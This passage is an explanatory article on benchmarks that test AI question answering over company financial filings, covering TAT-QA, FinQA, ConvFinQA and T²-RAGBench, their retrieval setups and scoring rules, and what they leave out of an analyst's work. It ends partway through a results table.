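# Benchmarks for retrieval-augmented question answering over financial reports, and what they leave out of an analyst's work

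## What analysts do with financial reports, and how a question-answering benchmark works

Companies whose shares trade on a stock exchange must publish detailed financial reports, and investors employ analysts to read them. In recent years researchers have built benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing AI systems, that measure how well a system answers questions from these reports. Each benchmark contains from about a hundred to many thousands of questions, along with the answers its creators treat as correct. Many of the tested systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes an answer from those passages.

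Answering questions from a report is only part of what an analyst does with it. Estimating how large a part requires evidence about analysts, which is patchy.

### What the reports contain

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires listed companies to submit regular reports, known as filings, and publishes them in a free database called EDGAR. The main one is the annual Form 10-K. *How to Read a 10-K/10-Q*, a guide from the SEC's investor education office, explains it item by item. The early items describe the business, its main risks and any significant lawsuits. Item 7 is "management's discussion and analysis", where executives explain in their own words why results changed and which estimates and assumptions went into the accounts. Item 8 contains the accounts, which an independent auditor has checked.

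Three statements make up the core of those accounts. The income statement shows revenue, costs and profit over the year. The balance sheet lists what the company owned and owed on the year's last day. The cash flow statement tracks money coming in and going out, which can differ a good deal from profit because a sale usually counts as revenue before the customer pays. The notes after the statements explain how the company arrived at the figures and break some of them down, for instance debt by the year it falls due.

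After each of the first three quarters the company also files a shorter report, Form 10-Q, whose accounts an auditor reviews but does not fully audit. No 10-Q covers the fourth quarter, so an analyst who wants fourth-quarter revenue has to subtract the nine-month figure in the third-quarter 10-Q from the annual figure in the 10-K. The company reports significant events, such as a merger, on Form 8-K, which is usually due within four business days. *Rethinking Retrieval* (Lumer, Melich and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual length of a 10-K as 100 to 300 pages and of a 10-Q as 30 to 80.

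The figures in the statements must follow Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US rulebook. Companies may also publish "non-GAAP" figures if they show how each one differs from the closest GAAP figure. A common example is adjusted EBITDA, which is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, excluding other items that management considers unusual. Because management chooses those items, two companies can use the same name for different quantities, and a question like "what was adjusted EBITDA?" has no settled answer until someone chooses a definition.

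In May 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter (Estrada, 2026, *Is quarterly reporting hurting investors or helping them?*). It was still a proposal on November 24, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) argued that the SEC had overstated the benefits.

### How much of the work rests on filings

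Sell-side analysts work for brokers and banks, and publish forecasts and recommendations for clients. Buy-side analysts work for the funds that invest the money. Lawrence Brown, Andrew Call, Michael Clement and Nathan Sharp (2015) surveyed 365 sell-side analysts, who rated private communication with a company's management as more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than its recent 10-Ks and 10-Qs. Brown, Call and colleagues (2016), in *The activities of buy-side analysts and the determinants of their stock recommendations*, surveyed 344 buy-side analysts at 181 investment firms and found that 10-Ks and 10-Qs were more useful to them than quarterly conference calls or management's earnings guidance. These analysts also valued sell-side analysts partly for the access to executives they could arrange.

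Filings ranked lower in a more recent survey, Brunswick Group's *2026 Investor Survey* (2026), which questioned 100 US buy-side analysts and portfolio managers in late 2025. Of these, 77% said meetings with top executives were very or extremely important. When they ranked four kinds of company material, 69% put the earnings call first or second, 63% the slides that go with it, 52% the 10-K or 10-Q, and 16% the earnings press release. This seems to reverse the 2016 result, but Brunswick asked what best helps an investor understand a company's "story", while Brown and colleagues asked what goes into a stock recommendation. Brunswick's sample was also small, and the firm advises companies on how to talk to investors.

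*Analyst Information Acquisition via EDGAR* (Gibbons, Iliev and Kalodimos, 2021) tracked what analysts did, rather than surveying them, by matching activity on the SEC's servers to the brokerage houses it came from. Analysts used EDGAR in 24% of their estimate updates and viewed eight filings on average. The 24% probably understates how often filings matter, since an analyst who reads a 10-K on the company's website or through a commercial data service does not appear in the server records. Analysts who consult filings tend to read several, whereas many benchmark questions concern only one.

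Investors also don't regard the shorter company announcements as a substitute. *What Investors Tell Us About Quarterly Reporting* (Peters and Winters, 2026) reports a survey by CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts. Fewer than 10% of respondents would give up the 10-Q and rely on earnings releases alone. Up to 77% pointed to features that the releases lack, including a fixed structure, fuller statements, an auditor's involvement and greater legal accountability. The institute has a position in this debate, and only about 5% of the 48,000 members it approached replied, so the sample may lean toward people who care about disclosure. Still, more than 2,500 working analysts and portfolio managers replied.

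These figures indicate that most analysts use filings alongside other inputs that no benchmark built on filings can contain, such as a conversation with the finance chief. They don't measure shares of working hours. Investors already use AI to answer questions about filings. In the Brunswick survey, 53% used it to search or synthesize SEC filings and 50% to answer narrow, specific questions. Only 23% used it to update their models or forecasts, and 51% named that task as one that worried them, compared with 13% for searching filings.

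### One request from start to finish

Suppose a fund manager asks an analyst in December 2026 whether the dividend of Harrow Tools, an invented manufacturer, is safe, and whether the fund should keep the shares.

The analyst first has to identify the company and the period. Harrow's financial year ends in June, so the latest 10-K is five months old, and there is a newer 10-Q for the quarter to September. To get figures for the most recent twelve months, the analyst takes the full year, adds the new quarter and subtracts the same quarter of the year before, which is also in the 10-Q. The analyst then has to find the right lines in the cash flow statements and decide what "safe" means. It might mean that free cash flow covers the dividend. Free cash flow is not a GAAP figure, but it is usually calculated as cash from operations minus capital spending.

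| $ million | Year to June 2026 | Plus: quarter to Sept. 2026 | Minus: quarter to Sept. 2025 | Twelve months to Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 520 | 90 | 130 | 480 |
| Capital spending | 210 | 60 | 50 | 220 |
| Free cash flow | 310 | 30 | 80 | 260 |
| Dividends paid | 196 | 51 | 47 | 200 |

Free cash flow of $260 million is 1.3 times the $200 million of dividends. Harrow reports a higher "adjusted" free cash flow, which adds back $70 million of restructuring payments and raises the cover to 1.65. But Harrow has made such payments three years running, so the analyst does not add them back. According to a note in the 10-K, the company began selling unpaid customer invoices to a bank last spring, which had brought forward $60 million of cash by the end of June. Without that $60 million, free cash flow is $200 million and the cover is 1.0. The shorter notes in the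 10-Q do not give the September amount, so the analyst has to assume it has not changed much and tell the manager about that assumption.

The analyst then has to make a judgment. A cover of 1.0 leaves no margin for a bad year, and the board may prefer to cut the dividend if a large loan falls due in 2027. The analyst might recommend selling part of the holding, or waiting for the next 10-Q if the price already reflects the risk.

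The derivation is the series of steps from source, period and definition through adjustments and arithmetic to the final figure. A mistake at any step can produce a believable number. In this derivation, 1.65, 1.3 and 1.0 all come from correct arithmetic on real lines in the accounts, as does 1.58, the result of using the 10-K without the 10-Q.

### How a RAG system looks for an answer

Cheng, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Financial Report Question-Answering*, built a RAG system of fairly typical design over the 10-Ks of all 500 companies in the S&P 500 share index. The software splits each document into 2,500-character passages, each overlapping the next by half so that a sentence on a boundary is not lost, and stores them in an index for fast search. When a question arrives, the system ranks the passages by relevance to it and gives the top few to the language model, with an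 instruction to answer from those passages alone.

There are two common ways to rank passages. BM25, the standard word-based method, scores a passage by how many of the question's words it contains. It gives more credit for rare words, less for each further repetition of a word, and adjusts for the passage's length. It is good at finding exact terms such as a product name, but a search for "revenue" can miss a table headed "net sales".

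Embedding-based ranking uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into a list of numbers (1,024 in this system), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then ranks passages by how close their lists are to the question's. A search for "revenue" can therefore find a passage that says "net sales", but it can also return a near-identical paragraph from another company's report.

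Because the weaknesses differ, many systems run a word search and an embedding search together and merge the results. Cheng and colleagues gave each passage the score

1 / (60 + rank in the word search) + 1 / (60 + rank in the embedding search).

A passage that comes third in one list and tenth in the other scores 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030. A passage that comes first in one list but is missing from the other scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so the formula favors passages that both methods find. A second, slower model then reads up to 30 of the merged passages alongside the question and reorders them, a step known as reranking. Five to ten of them usually go to the language model.

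Reranking raised the share of the system's answers that were at least "basically correct" from 33.5% to 49.0% and cut the share that were completely wrong from 35.3% to 22.5%. Lumer and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers saw a similar effect when they tested the search alone on 50 questions. The top five results contained half of the relevant passages before reranking, and all of them after a reranker reordered the top ten.

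This kind of search looks for text that resembles the question. In the Harrow case, the decisive passage is a note about selling invoices, which has no obvious connection to the word "dividend". An analyst knows from experience to look there, but a RAG system that searches once, with the manager's question as its query, is unlikely to find it.

### The parts of a benchmark, and three yardsticks

Every benchmark has a question, the evidence supplied to the system, a reference answer and a scoring rule. Cheng and colleagues took 1,500 questions from FinDER, a set of 5,703 that its makers derived from real financial inquiries about 10-Ks. The evidence was the whole collection of reports, and the reference answers were those that FinDER's makers treat as correct. A model judge, which is a language model that compares each answer with the reference, scored the answers from 1 to 10.

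The choice of evidence determines which skill the test measures. In a supplied-passage setting, the model receives the passage that contains the answer, so errors come from reading or arithmetic and are easy to diagnose. TAT-QA (2021), an early test on combined tables and text from financial reports, works this way. In a retrieval setting, the system must find the passage itself. This is closer to an analyst's position, but a wrong answer may come from the search or the model, and the score alone does not show which.

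Scoring rules vary even more. The simplest is final-answer accuracy, the share of questions whose last stated answer matches the reference, regardless of the steps before it. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one question, each marked met or not met. The scoring rule can change the result as much as the system does. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, 49.0% of answers earned at least an 8, which allows for minor omissions, while 13.8% of the same answers earned a 10. GPT-4.1 both wrote and graded the answers, which is a reason to treat the marks with some care.

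The Harrow request has three features that fit this format poorly, and each is useful for judging a benchmark. First, the period, the definition, the invoice adjustment and the final ratio must all be right, and a reply that gets only three of them right could mislead the manager. Final-answer accuracy gives the same score to a 1.0 reached by luck and a 1.0 reached by sound work. A lenient judge might pass an answer that leaves out the invoices, treating that as a minor omission. However, a single number is easy to check, and two graders will rarely disagree about it.

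Missing disclosure is another difficulty. Harrow's 10-Q did not give the September figure, and the right response was to estimate it and flag the estimate. Cheng and colleagues found that some of the questions their system failed needed information that a 10-K may not contain, particularly projections and comparisons with competitors. They had told the model not to speculate when the passages were insufficient. If it followed that instruction and declined to answer, it would still lose marks against a reference answer that contained a figure. A benchmark can avoid this by including only questions that the documents answer, but then its scores don't measure how a system behaves when the answer is missing.

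Finally, an analyst's work can be judged by the decision it supports. The manager wanted to know whether to keep the shares, but most benchmark questions would stop at the ratio. This is reasonable because a ratio can be marked right or wrong immediately, while a recommendation may take years to prove itself and sensible analysts disagree about it. But such a test normally counts every question equally, so an error that would cost the fund a trivial amount counts as much as one that would lead it to keep the shares until the company stopped paying a dividend.

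## TAT-QA: questions on a table and the paragraphs around it

TAT-QA tests what a system can do when it is given the right page. Each question comes with one table from a company's financial report and the paragraphs next to it, and the system has to copy or calculate an answer from them. The name stands for "tabular and textual". In *TAT-QA*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most earlier benchmarks used either running text or tables alone, while a reader of financial reports needs both. For example, a table may give its unit only in a header, and the sentence that explains what a line includes may be below the table.

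### Building the question set

The TAT-QA researchers, who came from two universities, the company 6Estates and Bloomberg, downloaded about 500 recent financial reports from a public website. They used software to find the tables and kept those with 3 to 30 rows and 3 to 6 columns, which left about 20,000 candidates. Annotators then kept a table only if at least two neighboring paragraphs described, analyzed or supplemented its contents, and rejected about two thirds of those they checked. TAT-QA has 16,552 questions on 2,757 tables with their paragraphs, from 182 reports. A third of 20,000 would be well over 6,000 tables, so the annotators presumably checked only some of the candidates.

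The average TAT-QA table has about nine rows and four columns and comes with fewer than five paragraphs of about 44 words each. Those paragraphs total roughly 200 words, a tiny fraction of a 10-K.

About 30 university students of finance or similar subjects wrote the questions, after passing an entry test with a 95% pass mark. They wrote at least six questions per table, some requiring extraction and others calculation. For each question, they recorded the answer, its source (the table, the text or both) and, if the answer was calculated, the derivation. Two verifiers checked every item, one after the other. The work took about three months.

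The students had to ask questions that would be useful in real financial analysis, but the researchers also encouraged questions that people without much finance knowledge could answer, preferably worded differently from the report. Such questions are easier to write consistently and leave less room for dispute about the answer, but they leave out most of the accounting judgment that analysts are paid for. Some questions still require finance knowledge. One asks for a company's gross profit margin, and answering it requires knowing that this means gross profit divided by revenue.

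### Lookups, lists, counts and arithmetic

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the questions with a Microsoft table that splits revenue into nine lines, such as gaming, devices and LinkedIn, for the years ending in June 2017, 2018 and 2019. A paragraph below it gives the revenue from "commercial cloud", a category that includes parts of several of those lines.

TAT-QA has four types of answer. The most common, at 43% of questions, is a single item copied from the page, such as LinkedIn's 2018 revenue of $5,259 million. Another 13% ask for several items, such as the two smallest revenue lines of 2017, LinkedIn and "Other". Only 2% ask for a count, such as how many revenue lines fell between $6,000 million and $6,500 million in 2019. The reference answer is 2, for devices and enterprise services. The remaining 42% need arithmetic. For the percentage increase in gaming revenue from $10,353 million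 to $11,386 million, the reference derivation is (11,386 - 10,353) / 10,353 = 9.98%.

A finer division by the kind of reasoning involved looks like this:

| What the system has to do | Example from the Microsoft table | Reference answer | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match words | LinkedIn revenue in 2018 | 5,259 million | 38.06% |
| Collect several items | Two smallest revenue lines in 2017 | LinkedIn, Other | 11.94% |
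| Compare | Year with the lowest revenue | 2017 | 5.65% |
| Count | Lines between 6,000 and 6,500 million in 2019 | 2 | 2.28% |
| Add | Commercial cloud revenue, 2017 and 2018 together | 42.8 billion | 2.37% |
| Subtract | 2018 revenue that did not come from devices | 105,226 million | 16.17% |
| Divide | Commercial cloud's share of 2019 revenue | 30.28% | 3.84% |
| Combine operations | Percentage change in gaming revenue, 2018 to 2019 | 9.98% | 19.69% |

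Half of the questions ask only for one or more items from the page. About two thirds of the arithmetic questions can be answered from the table alone. The cloud question is one of the harder ones because the system has to take $38.1 billion from the paragraph and $125,843 million from the table, notice that the units differ, and convert one of them before dividing.

### How the scoring works

For each question, a system submits an answer and a scale (thousand, million, billion, percent or none). The official scoring program, *tatqa_metric.py*, rounds a numerical answer to two decimal places, multiplies it by the scale and writes the result with four decimals. An answer of 9.98 with the scale "percent" becomes 0.0998. The program does the same to the reference answer and gives an exact-match score of 1 if the two are identical as text, and 0 otherwise. A system that submits the plain decimal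 0.0998 with no scale also scores 1. For answers in words, the program ignores capitalization, punctuation and the order of items in a list.

The other measure, F1, gives partial credit for words. Precision (P) is the share of words in the system's answer that also occur in the reference answer, and recall (R) is the share of words in the reference answer that the system produced. The score combines them:

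F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a system names only LinkedIn when the reference answer is "LinkedIn, Other", its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. For arithmetic and counting questions, the scoring program sets F1 equal to exact match, so a near miss of 9.97% scores zero, just as 50% would. Zhu and colleagues took this number-aware F1 from an earlier benchmark but changed it to take minus signs into account. The original ignored them and would have treated a loss of $5 million as a profit of $5 million.

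The scale is part of the answer. One question asks for a closing share price in March 2020, and the reference answer is 0.22. A system answered "0.22 million", so the scoring program compared 0.2200 with 220000.0000 and gave it zero on both measures. This strictness suits financial reports, because a reader who misses "in thousands" at the top of a table is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Language models often get the scale wrong. In *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) counted 445 wrong answers from a small model not yet trained on the task, and in 122 of them only the scale was wrong.

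The program also rejects some answers that a reader would accept. If a system gives LinkedIn's revenue as 5.259 billion instead of 5,259 million, the program rounds 5.259 to 5.26 before it multiplies, and the result doesn't match. A system that reported gaming growth of "10%" would also score zero, though an analyst might well write that in a note to a client.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

In 2021 the researchers' own model, TagOp, scored 58.0% F1 and 50.1% exact match on the 1,669 test questions. TagOp marked the table cells and words that looked relevant, chose one of ten operations, such as a sum or a percentage change, and predicted the scale of the answer separately. The best existing system the researchers adapted for comparison reached 46.9% F1. Human experts reached 90.8% F1 and 84.1% exact match on 301 of the test questions, but these experts were annotators who were trained finance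 students, not working analysts.

The researchers sampled 100 of TagOp's errors and found that 84 came from wrong or incomplete evidence, even though the model had just one small table and a few paragraphs to search. Only nine were wrong calculations.

The leaderboard that the benchmark's creators run on NExTplusplus' *TAT-QA* site shows steady progress up to January 2024. The top entry, TAT-LLM, is a language model adapted to such questions. It scores 88.4% F1 and 81.4% exact match, slightly below the human scores. NExTplusplus published the test answers in January 2024, so anyone can now score a model without asking the creators, but any model trained since then may have seen the answers.

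General-purpose models now answer most TAT-QA questions correctly. In *FINESSE-Bench*, Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues (2026) report that 28 of 31 models scored above 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 highest at 95.86%. Model size also makes little difference to the score. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), scored 92.21%, and a related model with 235 billion scored 92.51%. On questions modeled on the hardest level of the Chartered Financial Analyst exams, the same two models scored 53% and 75%. In *FinanceReasoning* (2025), most of the tested models likewise scored above 87% on the easier questions.

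These recent figures are not exact-match scores, so the 95.86% is not directly comparable with the human 84.1%. Stanishevskii and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to mark each answer as correct or incorrect, and it may accept answers that the official program would reject. The test setup seems to matter a good deal. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a smaller judge and reported 92.9% for GPT-5 mini. It also reported 80.0% for Fin-R1, a finance model that scored 91.07% in the test by Stanishevskii and colleagues. The prompts and settings may also have differed. The 11-point gap between the two Fin-R1 scores is more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the 28 models above 90%.

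In 2026, Dong and colleagues scored 87.00% exact match and 87.18% F1 on the official metric with a 7-billion-parameter model. They first had a model ten times larger write a short Python program for each training question, with the reference derivation as a hint, and kept only the programs that ran and produced the reference answer. They trained the small model on those programs, had it try the questions the large model had failed, and added its correct solutions to the training data. The small model had scored 46.33% before training, and the large model scored 69.55% without hints.

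Dong and colleagues tested only the 831 questions that come with a derivation, so their scores don't measure performance on simple lookups and aren't comparable with the leaderboard. The untrained small model's results show how much test conditions can change a score. Cao and colleagues reported 81.5% for it on a test that included the lookups and used a judge.

### FinQA and ConvFinQA: scoring the calculation

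TAT-QA stores a derivation for each calculated answer, but its scoring program doesn't use it. Two related benchmarks do score the calculation. For *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the researchers hired eleven finance professionals, who wrote 8,281 questions on single pages of S&P 500 companies' earnings reports. No page had more than one table, and the researchers excluded long or complicated tables. With each question the professionals wrote a reference program of up to five steps, built from a set of ten operations such as add, divide and table-average. *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) split those programs into steps and had experts write a question for each, which produced 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions. The questions in one conversation ask for the cost of share-based pay in 2010 (18.1), the related tax benefit (-6.3), the sum of the two (11.8), the same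 sum for 2009 (9.4) and finally the change (2.4). The program for the last answer is add(18.1, -6.3), add(14.6, -5.2), subtract(#0, #1), where #0 and #1 stand for the two sums.

Both benchmarks report two scores. Execution accuracy runs the system's program and compares the result with the reference answer, so it is a form of final-answer accuracy. Program accuracy replaces the numbers with symbols and checks whether the system's program is mathematically equivalent to the reference program. Execution accuracy overstates performance because a wrong calculation sometimes gives the right number, and program accuracy understates it because a question can have several valid calculations. In the Microsoft table, a system could find the 2018 revenue that did not come from devices by subtracting the devices line from the total or by adding up the other eight lines. Both give $105,226 million, but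 program accuracy would accept only the one that matches the reference.

Human scores show the size of this effect. Two outside professionals answered 200 FinQA questions and averaged 91.16% on execution accuracy but 87.49% on program accuracy. On ConvFinQA the figures were 89.44% and 86.34%. Program scoring also requires a system to use one notation. The system in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (Khatuya, Naidu et al., 2025) writes its calculations in Python. The ConvFinQA test set accepts only programs in the benchmark's own format, so Khatuya and Naidu's team had to report results on the development questions instead. Cao et al. and Stanishevskii et al. scored only the answers on both benchmarks.

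FinQA has remained harder than TAT-QA. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that TAT-QA's questions are shorter and more often require only extraction. The best FinQA system in 2021 reached 65.05% execution accuracy. In the tests by Stanishevskii and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on FinQA, with 82.74%, and GPT-5.2 scored highest on ConvFinQA, with 91.87%. Errors in FinQA's reference answers may explain some of the answers still marked wrong.

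### Limits and advantages of the format

If the annual report of Harrow Tools, the invented manufacturer whose dividend worried a fund manager, had gone into TAT-QA, one unit might have held the cash flow table and the paragraphs beside it. The students could have asked for the percentage change in capital spending, or for cash from operations minus capital spending. They could not have asked about the twelve months to September, because those figures need a 10-Q as well as the 10-K. They also could not have asked about the sale of customer invoices, because the note about it is in another part of the report.

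The questions are also written for a reader who already has the right table. "What is the closing price in March, 2020?" names no company, so a researcher has to rewrite it before using it to test search. Supplying the table removes much of the difficulty. Shu, Liu and Xie (2026), in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering*, built a system that had to search for its passages, and it answered 74.96% of TAT-QA questions correctly, with a tolerance of 1% on numbers. They used different models from those in the other tests, so the difference in scores does not show exactly how much having to search lowers accuracy.

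The figures needed to answer a TAT-QA question are always present, because the students started with a table and wrote questions that it answered. An analyst starts with a question and may find that the company has not disclosed the figures needed. TAT-QA therefore does not penalize a system that always produces a number, whether or not the evidence supports one.

Each question also has one right answer. This suits LinkedIn's revenue, which Microsoft states, but not Harrow's dividend cover, which depends on how the analyst treats the invoice sales. An exact-match scorer would need a single figure for the cover and would give no credit for the reasons behind it. The format is even less able to score a decision on whether to keep the shares. For *BizCompass*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) consulted more than ten financial institutions about the tasks that matter to them. They make a similar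 criticism of FinQA, which they say covers mostly calculations on tables and misses much of what those institutions prioritize.

It is less clear how much ignoring the derivation weakens TAT-QA's scoring. A system is unlikely to get exactly 9.98% from a wrong calculation, so a correct percentage is fairly good evidence of a correct calculation. Counts and years are weaker evidence. A system that counted the wrong two revenue lines would still answer "2", and one that guessed the year with the lowest revenue in a three-year table would be right a third of the time.

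In return for these limits, the scoring is easy to run and anyone can repeat it. The program always gives the same answer the same mark, needs no expert or model judge, and works on any number of questions. With 1,669 test questions, the random choice of questions shifts a score near 95% by only about one percentage point either way, compared with about four points if there were 100 questions.

Researchers can also count errors in the scale separately from errors in the number. After training, Dong and colleagues' small model made 108 errors instead of 445, and errors in scale alone fell from 122 to 22. The training depended on automatic checks of programs for 6,603 questions, of which the researchers kept 5,190. Having a finance professional read each one would have been slow and expensive.

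## T²-RAGBench: the same questions with the passage withheld

T²-RAGBench uses questions like those in TAT-QA, but the system has to find the table instead of being given it. Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) drew on TAT-QA, FinQA and ConvFinQA, and put the passages from all three into one collection of 7,318 documents. They had to rewrite the questions but kept the original answers, so comparing a system's score with and without the passage supplied gives some idea of how much having to search lowers it.

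### Questions that depend on their table

Across a collection of reports, TAT-QA's question about which year had the lowest revenue could have a different answer for every company. Strich and colleagues call such questions context-dependent. A context-independent question has exactly one correct answer, even without the passage.

Context-dependent questions can still test the part of a RAG system that writes the answer, and *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) uses them this way. It contains about 100,000 examples from twelve datasets, nearly half of them from TAT-QA and FinQA. Those questions kept their own passages, so no retrieval was needed. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku wrote the answers, and GPT-4 marked which sentences of the passage were useful for the question, which ones the answer had used, and whether the passage supported everything in the answer.

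These marks produce four scores. Suppose a passage has ten sentences, four of them useful, and the answer uses three of the useful ones and one other. Relevance, the useful share of the passage, is 4/10. Utilization, the share of the passage the answer used, is also 4/10. Completeness, the share of the useful sentences the answer used, is 3/4. Adherence is yes if the passage supports the whole answer and no otherwise.

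None of the four compares the number in the answer with the reference answer. GPT-4 could also label a sentence as "numerical reasoning" instead of citing support for it, so an answer that divided the right figures in the wrong order might still pass. Friel and colleagues found unsupported statements in only about 1% of the TAT-QA and FinQA answers, but the rate of wrong answers could be much higher. They checked GPT-4's marks against human marks on questions about a Jeep manual, which is weak evidence that the marks are reliable for financial tables.

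RAGBench was meant mainly for comparing automatic judges, and it is more informative for that purpose. GPT-3.5 scored 0.52 at picking out the unsupported TAT-QA answers, where guessing scores 0.50. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on RAGBench's own labels scored 0.83.

### Rewriting 23,088 questions

Strich and colleagues kept only questions with numerical answers. They took all 8,281 from FinQA, the first question from each of 3,458 ConvFinQA conversations, and 11,349 from TAT-DQA, a 2022 version of TAT-QA that uses the original report pages. About half of T²-RAGBench therefore derives from TAT-QA, but excludes its questions with lists or text as answers.

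Llama 3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, rewrote each question with the help of the company's name, its sector and the year of the report. The average question grew from 19 to 34 tokens (words or pieces of words). These four examples show what the model added:

| The original question asks for | The rewritten question adds |
|---|---|
| Accrued compensation and employee benefits in 2018 | Jabil Circuit, and the date August 31, 2018 |
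| Free cash flow in 2009 | Union Pacific, and the formula for free cash flow |
| Growth in net revenue from 2010 to 2011 | Entergy, and the causes of the change, including a tax settlement |
| Change in the growth of data center cost between two years | Adobe, and the fact that it was a decrease |

The rewriting added only what the Jabil question needed, but it also made the other three easier. The Union Pacific question supplies the company's formula for free cash flow, which subtracts dividends and all the cash used in investing. That is stricter than the usual definition, and an analyst comparing Union Pacific with another railroad would have to notice the difference. The Adobe question reveals the direction of the answer. The Entergy question repeats distinctive phrases from the passage, which makes the passage easier to find by matching words. It also names the wrong entity, since the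 passage covers Entergy Louisiana, a subsidiary, and the parent company reports its own results.

To check the rewriting, the researchers had Llama answer the old and new versions of the questions with the passage supplied. Its accuracy differed by at most two percentage points in any of the three parts, so the new questions require the same calculations. Because a test that supplies the passage can't show whether a question leads to only one passage, four financial experts also judged a sample of 100 questions from each part, before and after rewriting.

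Published accounts of that check disagree. Strich and colleagues presented the latest version of the benchmark, with 23,088 questions, at the computational linguistics conference EACL in March 2026. The text of the paper with that question count says that 11.8% of questions were context-independent before rewriting and 93% after, although its abstract gives 91.3% for the second figure. The experts' agreement was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, April 2026), which tested search methods on the same 23,088 questions, attributes lower figures to the paper: 7.3% before, 83.9% after and a kappa of 0.58. About 1,600 questions still have more than one reasonable answer if 93% is right, and about 3,700 if 83.9% is right.

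### Scoring the search

The benchmark scores the search separately from the answer. Recall at 3 is the share of questions for which the right document is among the top three results. Mean reciprocal rank at 3 (MRR@3) also depends on their order. Each question scores 1 if the right document comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and 0 otherwise, and MRR@3 is the average over all questions.

Suppose a system ranks documents for four questions, and the right one comes first, second, third and seventh. Its recall at 3 is 3/4, or 75%. Its MRR@3 is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 0) / 4 = 0.46. If the right document had come first for each of the first three questions, recall would still be 75%, but MRR@3 would rise to 0.75.

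Both measures count only one document per question as right. Strich and colleagues assume that only that document contains the answer, which is often untrue of financial reports. A 10-K gives last year's figures beside this year's, so the reports for 2018 and 2019 may both give 2018 revenue. A system that found the 2019 report could answer correctly and still score zero for retrieval.

The collection is also small compared with the one an analyst faces. Its documents average 924 tokens, about a page, so all 7,318 are about as long as 25 to 75 annual reports. In the paper's tests, MRR@3 fell as the collection grew and was below 0.50 at 3,000 documents.

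### Number Match

To score the answers, Strich and colleagues devised a measure called Number Match. If a is the absolute value of the reference answer and a* is the absolute value of the system's answer, the program calculates

q = (a* / a) × 10^(−round(log₁₀(a* / a)))

and accepts the answer if q is within 0.01 of 1. The logarithm finds the nearest power of ten between the two numbers, and the formula then removes it. For LinkedIn's revenue, the reference might be 5,259 and the system's answer 5.259. The ratio is 0.001, its logarithm is −3, and multiplying 0.001 by 10³ gives q = 1, so the answer passes. The program also accepts any answer below 0.01 when the reference is below 0.01 too.

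| Reference answer | System's answer | a* / a | q | Number Match | TAT-QA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,259 million | 5.259 billion | 0.001 | 1.000 | Correct | Wrong |
| 9.98% | 10% | 1.002 | 1.002 | Correct | Wrong |
| 9.98% | −9.98% | 1 | 1.000 | Correct | Wrong |
| 0.22 | 0.22 million | 1,000,000 | 1.000 | Correct | Wrong |
| 9.98% | 50% | 5.010 | 0.501 | Wrong | Wrong |

Number Match scores the first two rows more accurately, because those answers are right and TAT-QA's program rejects them. But the next two answers are badly wrong. The third reports growth as a decline, and the fourth gives a share price of $220,000 for a stock that closed at 22 cents.

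Number Match can accept answers with the wrong sign or scale, and investors care about both errors. Zhu and colleagues had stopped TAT-QA's F1 measure from confusing losses with profits, but Number Match confuses them again. In the Entergy passage, net revenue falls from $1,043.7 million to $886.2 million, a drop of 15.1%, but a system that reported growth of 15.1% would pass. Number Match would also have accepted all the scale errors that Dong and colleagues counted on TAT-QA. Its rule for small numbers can be even looser. If the reference is a change of 0.8%, written as 0.008, an answer of 0.001 passes.

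### Results with the passage and with search

Strich and colleagues tested Llama 3.3-70B with the top three documents from several kinds of search, with the right document, and with no document.

| What the model received | Right document in the top three | Correct by Number Match |
|---|---|---|
| No document | – | 5.1% |
| Embedding search, then a reranker | 33.0% | 30.5% |
| Embedding search | 39.8% | 35.8% |
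| Search over summaries, full documents to read | 46.3% | 39.5% |
| Embedding search merged with BM25 | 49.4% | 40.9% |
| The right document | 100% | 72.7% |

The model could rarely answer from memory (5.1%). Even with the best search, it scored 32 points lower than when it was given the passage. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored almost the same, with 41.0% after the merged search and 73.7% with the passage.

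Summaries improved retrieval, but when the model had to answer from the summaries themselves, accuracy fell to 22.2% because they often omitted the figure needed for the answer.

The researchers also examined 1,583 of the errors that the models made when given the right document. Most were arithmetic mistakes, misread tables or unnecessary reasoning. About 6% came from faulty rewriting of the questions, usually because the new question asked for a percentage when the original asked for an amount, and about 5% came from unclear original questions. These two problems affect roughly 3% of all the questions, so they lower the highest possible score only slightly.

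On the TAT-DQA questions, embedding search put the right document in the top three 28.4% of the time, yet the model answered 29.6% correctly. When given the document, it answered only 69.2% correctly, so 28.4% recall should have produced about 20% correct answers. The extra ten points probably came from other documents that contained the same figure, from the model's memory, or from numbers that passed because Number Match is lenient, but the scores don't show which.

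### The April 2026 comparison

Akarsu and colleagues set out to compare ten search methods on the whole benchmark but reported results for nine. They used a newer embedding model from OpenAI and searched documents without splitting them.

| Search method | Right document in the top three | MRR@3 |
|---|---|---|
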